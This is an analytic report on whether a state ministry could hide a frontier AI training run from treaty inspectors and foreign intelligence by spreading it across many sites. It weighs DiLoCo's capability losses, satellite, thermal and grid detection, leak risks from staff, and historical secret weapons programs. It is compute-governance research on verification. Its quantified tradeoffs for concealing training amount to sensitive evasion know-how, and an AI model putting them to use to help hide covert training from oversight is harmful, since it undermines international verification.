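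Negotiators can reduce the gain by changing the rules. After studying distributed training, MIRI added a memory limit for unregistered clusters. It estimates this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and force an evader to use five times as many nodes. *The Closing Window* suggests governments could lower the size limit further, although this would make monitoring more intrusive. They could also ask internet providers or intelligence agencies to look for distributed training.

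Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips through their supply chain, which a small number of companies control. If inspectors know that 88,000 H100-equivalents are missing, it matters much less how many buildings hold them.

The gain also depends on what a treaty allows everyone else to do. In an online discussion of Plan A, someone replying on behalf of the AI Futures Project wrote that a covert project with 100,000 chips, slightly more than the ministry has, would bring little geopolitical advantage under Plan A, in which open projects keep advancing, but might bring more during a long halt to AI development. A critic answered that espionage had a better than 70% chance of exposing such a project and that its chips would probably wear out after about five years. The percentage is one person's guess, but if chips wear out that quickly, a long secret program would need new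 ones, wherever it kept them.

Treaties may also become harder to enforce over time. Astral Codex Ten notes that better chips and algorithms could eventually let someone train a dangerous model on the kind of hardware a university owns. Countries that distrust each other could then no longer rely on a treaty, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. But a state might not need to disperse its training by then, since one small site could be enough.

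Even without a treaty, the ministry could gain from dispersal if it expects an attack, because some of its sites might survive. Arnold describes rivals who respond to a threatening AI project with cyberattacks or missile strikes. None of these writers makes this argument for dispersal, but it follows from the threat Arnold describes.

### Where the answers disagree

The choice between these answers depends on five points:

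1. Splitting the training may cost the ministry little, or it may weaken the model so much that better secrecy isn't worth the price.
2. Foreign services may struggle to find ten sites of 10 megawatts, or they may find them about as easily as one large site by following chips, cables and people.
3. More sites may mean more people who can reveal the program, or they may let the ministry tell each person less about it.
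4. Treaty inspectors who look for large sites could miss a dispersed program, while inspectors who count chips might notice the missing hardware either way.
5. The remaining sites may be able to carry on after an attack, or the attacker may be able to stop them all by disabling something they share.

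## How much capability a state loses by spreading its training

How much capability the ministry loses depends mainly on how often its ten sites exchange updates. If they exchange updates after every step, they train the same model a single site would, but they need very fast links. If the ministry accepts some loss of quality, the sites can exchange updates less often and use slower links.

### How much data the sites have to send

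A step means working through one batch of data and then adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that training changes. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, each parameter takes up 2 bytes, and a step lasts 10 seconds. One complete set of changes is then 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. A site that sends a set after every step needs

1,600 Gbit ÷ 10 s = 160 Gbit/s

one way, and about as much again to receive. If it sends a set only every 100 steps, the average falls to 1.6 Gbit/s. At that speed a transfer takes as long as the 100 steps themselves, so the site has to keep training while it sends.

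The saving can be smaller in practice. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated the links between sites training a model with 405 billion parameters. Synchronizing every 100 steps instead of every step reduced the bandwidth needed to keep the chips computing 95% of the time only about tenfold, from 324 Gbit/s to 34 Gbit/s.

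The ministry would probably train a bigger model than either of these. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data per parameter, and training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token. At that ratio, the ministry's 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would suit a model of about 1.9 trillion parameters. With 10-second steps, each site would need to send about 3,100 Gbit/s to synchronize every step, or an average of 31 Gbit/s to synchronize every 100 steps.

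### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method for synchronizing less often is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Google DeepMind researchers Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, designed it for groups of chips with poor connections between them. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts the round with the same model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps without contacting the others.
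3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved and sends the difference.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second optimizer, the "outer" one, uses the average to update the shared model, and every site receives the result.

With M sites, where θ stands for the parameters, the last three steps are

Δₘ = θ(old) − θₘ

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M

θ(new) = OuterOpt(θ(old), Δ).

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and after 100 steps it is 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another. It fell by 0.10 and 0.06, an average of 0.08, so simple averaging would set it to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, which takes earlier rounds into account. If those rounds also lowered the parameter, the optimizer may set it a little below 0.92.

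Douillard and colleagues found that DiLoCo training on eight workers performed as well as fully synchronized training while communicating 500 times less. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into pieces and sends them at different times while training continues. This reduces peak traffic as well as average traffic.

### Why the model gets worse

When a site trains alone for 100 steps, its copy of the model gradually drifts from the others, so it calculates its later changes from a model that no other site has. Averaging then wastes some of the work. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* compares this to two copies descending parallel valleys with a hill between them. Each reaches lower ground, but their average may be on the hill. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) also treats poorer averaging as the drawback of DiLoCo's reduced communication.

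Charles and colleagues measured how this loss of capability changes with model size and the number of copies. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four or eight copies that synchronized every 30 steps. They tuned the settings separately for DiLoCo and for ordinary training, and gave both the same amount of data. They then used the results to predict good settings for models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, and trained those too.

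The table gives the change in loss compared with ordinary training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a positive number means a worse model.

| Parameters | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

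The penalty shrinks as models grow, which favors dispersing large runs, but this trend is less certain at the largest sizes tested. With four copies, the gap rose from 0.18% at 4 billion parameters to 0.29% at 10 billion. This may only mean that the predicted settings were slightly off. Even so, the ministry's model would be almost 200 times larger than the largest one in the study, and it would have ten copies.

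Charles and colleagues also found that DiLoCo improves training slightly even with a single copy, because of the outer optimizer. The ministry could get that improvement at one site, so to measure the effect of dispersal it should compare eight copies with one copy that also uses DiLoCo. At 2.4 billion parameters, the loss was 2.351 with eight copies and 2.317 with one, a difference of 1.5%.

That sounds trivial, but loss falls very slowly as developers add computing. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted for a single copy, it falls in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.0961. They gave each model 20 tokens per parameter, so doubling the parameters quadruples the computing, and loss falls with computing raised to the power of only about 0.048. To make up the difference, a developer with eight copies would need

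(2.351 ÷ 2.317)^(1 ÷ 0.048) ≈ 1.35

times as much computing. Epoch AI, using the same study, puts the cost of going from one node to eight at 1.5 times. It then extrapolates to 10,000 nodes and gets a factor of six, which it calls a naive estimate.

The same extrapolation gives a factor of about 1.6 for ten sites. The ministry's 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then produce a model about as good as one trained at a single site with 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI says the computing used in frontier training has recently grown about fivefold a year, so the ministry would fall three to four months behind. This estimate is probably too pessimistic if the penalty keeps shrinking as models get larger, though nobody has tested that on a model this large.

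### When a site is too small for the model

In DiLoCo, every site has to hold the whole model. A 1.9-trillion-parameter model takes up 3.8 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, and training needs several times more for working data. If the ministry's chips have 80 gigabytes of memory each, as an H100 does, each of its ten sites has about 700 terabytes, so the model would fit easily.

A much smaller site couldn't hold the model. A site with 16 H100 chips, the registration limit in MIRI's draft treaty, has only about 1.3 terabytes of memory. A developer with sites that small could train a smaller model on much more data, but this would use computing power inefficiently. Or it could divide the model among several sites, each holding some of the layers. The sites would then have to pass intermediate results to one another throughout every training step, which requires much more frequent communication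 than DiLoCo.

### What developers have actually trained

Google published the most careful recent tests in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a version of DiLoCo in which sites no longer wait for one another. A central program collects pieces of the model from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends back an update. Models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, each trained using eight separate groups of chips, all matched the results of ordinary training. In a longer test, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% across text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training.

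The same paper simulates chip failures, which often interrupt large training runs. With 150,000 simulated chips, ordinary training spent 88% of its time on useful work, while training split across eight independent groups of chips spent 98%. But the ministry could divide its chips into independent groups inside one building, so it wouldn't need ten sites to get this benefit.

Google has also used the method over long distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the company's announcement, describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which Google says was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. These are a developer's reports about its own method, and the models are small. The 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, so the ministry's run would be 15,000 times larger.

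Covenant-72B is a larger run over the ordinary internet, and its organizers rewarded participants for the computing power they contributed. According to Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, it has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to

6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is roughly a thousandth of the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4 in September 2025. The participants synchronized every 30 steps. They sent only the largest changes and compressed them, which made the messages more than 146 times smaller. Each participant kept a record of the changes it had left out and added them to later messages.

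Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centers. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above LLM360 K2 at 65.5% and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B at 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, below K2 at 82.9% and LLaMA-2-70B at 84.3%. The three models trained on different data, so these scores can't isolate the effect of distributed training, but they do rule out a severe loss of quality at this scale. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024, but that it may seem old-fashioned in 2026.

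Other developers claim to have trained larger models. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says it trained one with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile. Macrocosmos AI announces distributed training at the scale of 100 billion parameters in *Orion-100B*. The company has worked on dividing the model among participants so that nobody has to hold all of it. Both claims come from the companies themselves, and a parameter count doesn't establish how much computing a run used. Even if 0G Labs used the usual 20 tokens per parameter, its run would have taken about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 1/300 of the computing used to train Grok 4.

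The largest commercial sites have also kept growing. Lee (2025) calculated that Microsoft's Atlanta data center could carry out 23 GPT-4-scale training runs a month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*).

Training runs over the internet lag behind the frontier partly because they lack chips. Epoch AI thinks slow connections probably won't limit such runs for some time, but doubts that the groups behind them can gather enough computing power to catch up this decade. The ministry already has its chips, and they all have one owner, so it also doesn't have to check work from strangers. It would still have to scale up the method about a thousandfold from Covenant-72B, which could reveal new problems.

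Robi Rahman's modeling in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026) suggests that a well-funded developer could train models above current regulatory thresholds across many small sites, despite large losses in efficiency. But these estimates extrapolate far beyond the scale of any experiment.

### Training that needs less communication

These comparisons mostly concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a lot of computing for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces the more successful attempts. Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute because most of the chips can generate attempts independently, even using a version of the model that is a few updates old.

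Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a run in which the American company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters, drawing on attempts at tasks generated by more than 800 nodes. The nodes that generated attempts used about four times as much computing as those that updated the model. If the ministry started with a good openly available model and spent most of its computing on reinforcement learning, dispersal might therefore reduce its capability less than the pretraining figures imply.

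### Linking a few large campuses

The 23 sites in Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run synchronize after every step instead of using DiLoCo. The model therefore loses no quality, but the sites depend on very fast private fiber.

The run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters and take about 5 seconds to process each batch. To add no more than 5% to the training time, the sites have to exchange their updates within a quarter of a second. With links of 6 million Gbit/s between neighboring sites, the exchange takes about 220 milliseconds. Most of that time is spent sending the data, since light needs only 24 milliseconds to travel the network's 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Epoch AI prices this network at $410 million, while the data center buildings would cost about $90 billion and the computing hardware over $150 billion more.

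No one has built it, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the links would add points of failure and make the engineering harder. But companies have tried the same approach on a smaller scale. In a May 2025 test, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart.

### What the ministry would have to choose

The ministry's sites are smaller than Epoch AI's campuses, but the ministry could use the same approach. Epoch AI assumes that buried fiber costs about $53,000 per kilometer to install, so a 1,000-kilometer network would cost around $53 million before equipment, less than 2% of the ministry's $3 billion. If the ministry can lay the fiber, it can split its program among ten sites and lose almost no capability. It would accept the losses from DiLoCo mainly to avoid building such a conspicuous network, or because it couldn't get fast enough links.

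The table estimates how much more computing the ministry would need to match the model it could train at one site. The last two rows extend Epoch AI's naive extrapolation. The ministry would need 5,500 tiny sites to keep each one under the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

| Arrangement | Computing needed, compared with one site | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Few large campuses, synchronizing every step | About the same, with up to 5% more time | Fast private fiber |
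| Ten sites using DiLoCo | About 1.6 times | A weaker model, or a longer run |
| 5,500 tiny sites using DiLoCo | More than 5 times | Heavy losses from averaging, and too little memory at each site |

Spreading training across large campuses preserves nearly all the capability, but the campuses remain visible. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* already tracks many of them with satellite images and permits. Tiny sites are harder to see, but on these figures they would waste more than four fifths of the ministry's computing. The ministry would also have to deal with the lack of memory.

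With ten sites, the ministry could make up the loss by training for longer. If DiLoCo requires 1.6 times as much computing, the 100-day run would take 160 days on the same chips. A ministry that wants a model for one military task could probably wait the extra two months, though a company racing to release a product might not. With 5,500 tiny sites, the delay would be more than a year.

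## Whether many small sites are harder to detect from outside than one large site

Splitting the training run would take the ministry some extra time or money, but it might make the program harder for foreign intelligence services to detect. Each of the ten small sites would be less conspicuous than one 100-megawatt site, but a service would have to find only one of them to start investigating.

### What foreign services can collect from a distance

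For decades, states have used satellites to look for each other's secret nuclear facilities and radar to detect missile tests. The first nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on such remote methods alone, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). An intelligence service could look for the ministry's program through satellite images, heat, electricity use and network traffic.

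Satellite images are most useful during construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, that the developer Khazna planned at 100 megawatts, the same size as the ministry's program. An image from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. A foreign intelligence service would therefore have much more time to notice the ministry's preparations than to notice its 100-day training run.

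The cooling equipment is often the best clue that a finished building is a data center. A 10-megawatt data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that large cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A 1-megawatt data center is harder to identify because its cooling equipment looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's.

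In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared images particularly promising because the heat from so many chips is difficult to mask. Scher and Thiergart add that a working data center may stay at nearly the same temperature day and night. Thermal images are also improving. SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, can take them at a resolution of 3.5 meters. But the Federation of American Scientists leaves their use to future research, so it isn't clear how small a data center thermal images could reveal.

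A service could also steal electricity records or use devices that measure activity on the grid. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a site's computing from its energy use, but they warn that this may be precise enough to detect only large violations. Demand that stays high around the clock is unusual, but data centers share it with smelters, paper mills and chemical plants, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or 75 megawatts each on average. A service that knew only the power demand couldn't be sure that even the ministry's single large site was an AI data center.

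Grid records also omit power that a site generates for itself, but the generators may be visible. According to the Federation of American Scientists, aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, although the permits being offered covered only 15.

Spreading training across many sites creates network traffic that a single site could keep inside the building. Each of the ministry's ten sites would have to send about 31 gigabits per second on average, even if they synchronized only every 100 steps. Encryption would hide the contents of this traffic, but not necessarily its volume or regular timing. A foreign intelligence service would need a way to observe the cables, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how small a program it could detect this way.

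### What public trackers find and miss

Intelligence services don't publish how many data centers they miss, so the best evidence comes from public trackers, which are improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered only 13 American sites. Epoch AI has since expanded the list to 96 sites, which together have 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, an average of 157 megawatts each.

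Epoch AI learns of most sites from news, company announcements, social media and other databases, then studies them using satellite images and permits. It warns that it is missing many data centers below 100 megawatts, partly because it prioritizes the largest sites, and that together these could have significant computing capacity. Most of the sites it covers are in the United States, where local governments often publish permits. A secretive state might publish nothing. All ten of the ministry's small sites would also be far below 100 megawatts.

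The Federation of American Scientists focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may occupy ordinary commercial or industrial buildings. It also doubts that analysts could reliably find even large data centers in satellite images without knowing where to look. Epoch AI found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, only after reading that the company was building there. An intelligence service looking for a secret site would probably also need a lead, such as a tip from a person or evidence of a purchase.

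Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about satellites. They rely on a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. In its test sample, it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. It was not tested on any between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Its success rate on known data centers also doesn't measure false alarms. If such a program wrongly flagged 0.1% of a million ordinary buildings, analysts would have to check 1,000 of them.

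The test also does not show what happens when a state deliberately hides a site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that no one could fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. The ministry's single site would have 88,000 and each of its ten sites about 8,800, so its two options fall near opposite ends of this range.

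Analysts can measure a large site much more reliably than they can find one. Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity have come to between 77% and 118% of figures from other evidence, though in principle they could be off by a factor of two in either direction because the same equipment can run at different settings. The errors are larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, and later learned that it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. For Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists reports estimates of 200 to 500 megawatts, against an expected 300.

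If a foreign intelligence service found the ministry's single site and estimated its power to within a factor of 1.4, the estimate would fall between 71 and 140 megawatts, or about 63,000 to 123,000 H100-equivalents. With a dispersed program, the larger error would probably come from sites the service missed.

### How size and number trade off

No one has measured how a secret data center's chance of discovery changes with its size. A simple model can still show what the ministry's choice depends on, although it is only an illustration and its numbers are invented. Suppose a foreign service finds a site of size s with probability

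P = 1 − exp(−k sᵃ).

The site's visibility is k sᵃ, where s is its size, k reflects how well the service searches, and a reflects how much size matters. A site a tenth as large has a tenth of the visibility if a = 1 and a hundredth if a = 2.

Now divide a program of total size C equally among n sites, and suppose that finding one has no effect on the chance of finding another. The service misses the whole program only if it misses every site. Multiplying those chances together means adding the visibilities, so the total is

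n × k (C ÷ n)ᵃ = k Cᵃ n¹⁻ᵃ,

and the chance of finding at least one site is

P = 1 − exp(−k Cᵃ n¹⁻ᵃ).

Suppose the service has a 90% chance of finding the single 100-megawatt site, which gives that site a visibility of about 2.3. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites a similar target for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is to detect about 90% of significant diversions of nuclear material. The agency has inspectors and nuclear accounts, so its target isn't evidence of what satellites can achieve against data centers. The table shows what happens if the ministry uses ten sites instead.

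| Value of a | Chance of finding any particular small site | Chance of finding at least one of ten | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 21% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 21% | 90% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 99.9% | 5.2 |

Spreading training across many small sites makes it less likely that outsiders will find at least one only if each 10-megawatt site has less than about a 21% chance of being discovered.

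The evidence is mixed. Koopmanschap and Barten call sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents "mostly detectable" if no one is hiding them. If that means a better than even chance for each site, a service would almost certainly find at least one of the ten, and dispersal would backfire. The gaps in Epoch AI's data below 100 megawatts suggest a much lower chance, but a government that feared a secret program would look harder for small sites than Epoch AI does. The ministry would also try to hide its sites, which is probably easier with small ones. On balance, a may well be above 1, but nobody has shown that it is as high as 2.

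A single value of *a* also can't describe a sudden drop in detection. If satellites detect sites well down to some size and then fail, the result depends mostly on whether the ministry's sites are above or below that size. At about 10 megawatts, they would be very close to the smallest size that the published evidence covers.

Some risks don't shrink with the site. Even a small data center needs workers and deliveries, and any of them could give it away. Adding a fixed visibility f for each site makes the total

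k Cᵃ n¹⁻ᵃ + f n.

With f = 0.02, each site has about a 2% chance of exposure regardless of its size. If a = 2, the results are as follows.

| Number of sites | Visibility from size | Fixed visibility | Chance of at least one discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 0.02 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 87% |

Dividing the program among more sites helps the ministry hide it up to a point, after which further division makes exposure more likely. A hundred tiny sites are almost invisible from above, but each one could be exposed in some other way. Ten sites would have no advantage over one if f were about 0.23, which corresponds to a 21% chance of exposure at each site.

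The chance of detection also grows with time, because a service gets another opportunity whenever a satellite passes or an analyst receives a new lead. If we leave out f and assume that the 90% for one site and the 21% for ten, with a = 2, are the chances over two years, they would rise to 99% and 37% after four years of searching at the same rate. Dispersal might therefore keep a short program hidden but only delay the discovery of a long one.

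### Why the discoveries would be linked

The ministry's sites would not be independent, because the same organization would plan them all, perhaps with the same contractors and building design, and a network would connect them.

Public trackers already use one discovery to make another. Epoch AI confirmed that the buildings in Mississippi were Amazon's by comparing them with an Amazon data center it had previously identified in Indiana. It also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's. CNAS's *Commercial satellites — not U.S. intelligence — revealed China's missile program* (2021), a commentary from a Washington think tank, describes a similar case involving Chinese missile silos. After one missile field was discovered in June 2021, researchers at the Federation of American Scientists used satellite images to find more than 100 suspected silos elsewhere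 in late July.

Leads like these don't change the chance that an intelligence service finds a first site, but they help it find more sites afterward. The network linking the sites could provide more leads, since MIRI expects that evidence at one node could expose the rest.

A shared design can also affect the chance of a first discovery. When a = 1, each small site has a 21% chance of being found, and the model gives a service a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the sites were so similar that the service would find either all of them or none, that chance would fall to 21%, but a success would expose the whole program. Because the model treats the sites as independent, it probably overstates the chance of a first discovery and understates how much a service would learn from it.

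### Finding a site without recognizing the program

A service that photographs a 10-megawatt data center may not know that it belongs to the ministry. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that there are 335 to 1,325 data centers larger than 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low because it leaves out some company-owned and Chinese facilities. The service would have to work out which ten of these were training the same model. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can even distinguish AI data centers from other kinds, which helps explain why they prefer to track chips.

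This could matter more than the chance of detection. Suppose again that a = 1 and the sites are independent, so a service has the same 90% chance of finding the single site as of finding at least one of the ten. If it would correctly identify the large site half the time, its overall chance of success there is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. If it would identify each small site only one time in ten, its chance of finding and identifying any of them is

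1 − (1 − 0.21 × 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 19%.

Dispersal would then more than halve the risk of exposure without making a first discovery any less likely.

Dispersal would also limit what the service learned about the program's size. With a = 1, the service would find two of the ten sites on average, or about a fifth of the program's capacity. With a = 0.5, it would almost certainly find at least one site, but on average it would still find only about half of them. A rival could therefore be more likely to suspect that a program exists if it is dispersed, but less likely to know its size.

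That advantage depends on the service failing to connect the sites. Once it had identified one, it could look again at buildings it had already photographed and dismissed, using archived satellite images to check when each one appeared and whether they shared a design. Ten sites could go unrecognized for years and then all be recognized within weeks.

### Hiding the purpose of one visible site

If the ministry only wants to hide what it is training, it may not need to disperse. Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is easy to see and measure. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at one of its buildings and estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has 199,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the ministry's total. But it lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)", even though the site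 isn't being used for a secret military program.

What kind of work a site does is even harder to determine than who uses it. A government could openly build a large data center for its ministries and use part of it to train a military model. A foreign intelligence service would know roughly how much computing the site could do, but not how much of it went to the military.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that closer measurements of a data center's power use could indicate whether it is developing AI or running finished systems. Scher and Thiergart are encouraged by earlier attempts to classify computing work this way, but they say it is unclear whether the methods would work against an operator trying to defeat them. Their proposal also relies on sensors at the data center and temporary access to its code. A foreign intelligence service without that access would have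 much less evidence.

A ministry that hid a military program in a civilian data center would have to give up some of the isolation of a classified site, because the building would need believable civilian users and staff to serve them. A fenced site on a military base would be easier to guard, but foreign analysts would be more likely to guess that its work was military.

A ministry's cover story for a large data center might not reassure a cautious rival. If the rival assumes that any large government data center could be training military AI, it will respond to the site's capacity whatever the ministry says about its purpose. The ministry would then have to hide the capacity itself, which would make spreading it across many small sites more useful.

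## Whether more sites mean more leaks

An analyst who finds one of the ministry's 10-megawatt buildings in a satellite image may never work out what it is for, but an employee might reveal it. The detection model above gave each site the same small chance of exposure regardless of size, and much of that chance comes from people leaking. Ten sites need more people than one, so the added risk of leaks could cancel out what the ministry gains by hiding from satellites.

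### How extra sites add people and payments

Some work, such as repairs, depends on the number of chips, which is the same in either case. But each site needs a manager, electricians, fuel deliveries, a construction crew and guards, and keeping one guard post staffed day and night takes about five people.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that exposure grows in proportion to the number of sites, whereas a small team could in principle run centralized training in one secure building. But the evader it considers has hundreds or thousands of tiny sites rather than ten.

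The research team hardly grows when the ministry spreads its chips across ten buildings instead of one, because it needs a research team either way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted the contributors that developers named for three well-known models, and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out suppliers and the staff who build and maintain data centers.

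A rough calculation shows how much the extra staff might matter. Suppose the program has 500 researchers, engineers and managers, plus 100 site staff at a single site or 300 across ten. If each person independently has a 0.1% chance of exposing the program in a year, the chance that at least one does so is

one site: 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

ten sites: 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

These numbers are invented, but dispersal makes only a modest difference because the project needs most of the same people either way. Discipline matters more, since the totals would fall to about 6% and 8% if the ministry could reduce each person's chance of leaking to 0.01%. People also don't act independently, since one alarming test result could push several colleagues to talk at once.

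More sites also require more transactions. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) reports that American technology companies often ask land sellers and local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before they build a data center. In Mason County, a landowner named Grosser turned down an offer, and five months later local officials said at a public meeting that a developer was considering the county for a data center. A ministry that bought land for ten sites would have to approach more landowners like Grosser.

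Dispersal has less effect on the two largest sources of evidence, chip purchases and the hiring of researchers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a foreign intelligence service could notice if some of them disappeared from public work. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov similarly noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

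### Why a state has less to fear than a private evader

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* rates whistleblower programs "High" in effectiveness against private evaders but "Low" against states. A government that offers rewards for information can't easily reach employees of a secret program in another country, and those employees would know that talking to a foreign government could send them to prison. The paper makes a similar distinction about spending, saying that investigators can easily detect purchases on this scale by private buyers in market economies.

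A defense ministry can use staff who already hold security clearances and facilities the government already runs. About four million Americans held clearances in 2019, for example, and the defense department could assign some of them to guard or maintain a new site. If it used existing government facilities, it would not have to rely on a land seller to stay quiet, and it would have fewer local officials to consult. Each extra site would therefore add less risk of a leak than it would for a company.

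People with clearances can still leak, however, and distant sites can be harder to protect. Edward Snowden, a cleared contractor, took secret documents from a National Security Agency facility in Hawaii and gave them to journalists in 2013. Officials told Reuters that the agency had not yet installed its newest anti-leak software there, partly because the site lacked network capacity. The ministry would have to keep ten sites up to the same standard.

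*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) describes how AI could search camera footage and travel records for signs that someone is meeting a foreign intelligence officer. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, thinks this will make spies' work harder, but he doubts that any system could tell a careful spy's dropped paper cup from ordinary litter.

AI may also reduce the number of people who know what the program does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that automation will replace some engineers but says that people may still construct and maintain data centers. Dispersal would then increase the risk of exposure by a larger proportion. If the central team in the calculation above shrank from 500 to 100 while the site staff stayed the same, the yearly chance of exposure would be about 18% with one site and 33% with ten.

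### Four secret weapons programs

We can test these arguments against historical programs. The last column of the table shows how long it took for the public to learn of each program or, for Biopreparat, for a defector to reveal its purpose to a foreign government.

| Program | How far it spread | Audiences in the dark | Audiences that knew or suspected | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, United States | Three main sites, plus universities and contractors | The public, most of Congress, Germany and Japan | Soviet intelligence | Almost 3½ years |
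| Biopreparat, Soviet Union | About 18 main institutes and plants | The public and most other governments | Western services, which suspected a weapons program but didn't know its scale | About 15 years |
| Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 | More than 20 sites | The public and international inspectors | Foreign services, which suspected Iraq wanted a bomb but missed most of the sites | About 9 years |
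| Fordow, Iran | One plant inside a mountain | The public and international inspectors | American, British and French intelligence | About 3 years |

### The Manhattan Project

*Documents from Restricted Data*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein, lists a March 1942 note about the American atomic bomb program in which President Roosevelt demanded "absolute secrecy". The program still spread widely. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* describes a map with three major sites, at Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, along with universities, industrial contractors and some locations in Canada.

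Only seven or eight members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project when congressional leaders secretly passed $800 million for it, according to the Statecraft interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Even this small group nearly leaked the secret. House Speaker Sam Rayburn saw one of the members talking to a reporter, took the reporter aside and appealed to his patriotism to keep the story out of the press.

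The number of workers made the project's existence harder to hide. In February 1945 Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, wrote in a *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that the project's installations employed 120,000 people and that members of Congress were hearing about it from constituents. The War Department had funded it from broad budget lines, including "Expediting Production", and had refused to let Harry Truman's Senate committee visit the installation at Pasco, Washington. Congressman Albert Engel was threatening to demand an investigation, so Patterson suggested showing him the costs of land, housing and roads, which would account for some of the $1.2 billion spent without revealing the project's purpose.

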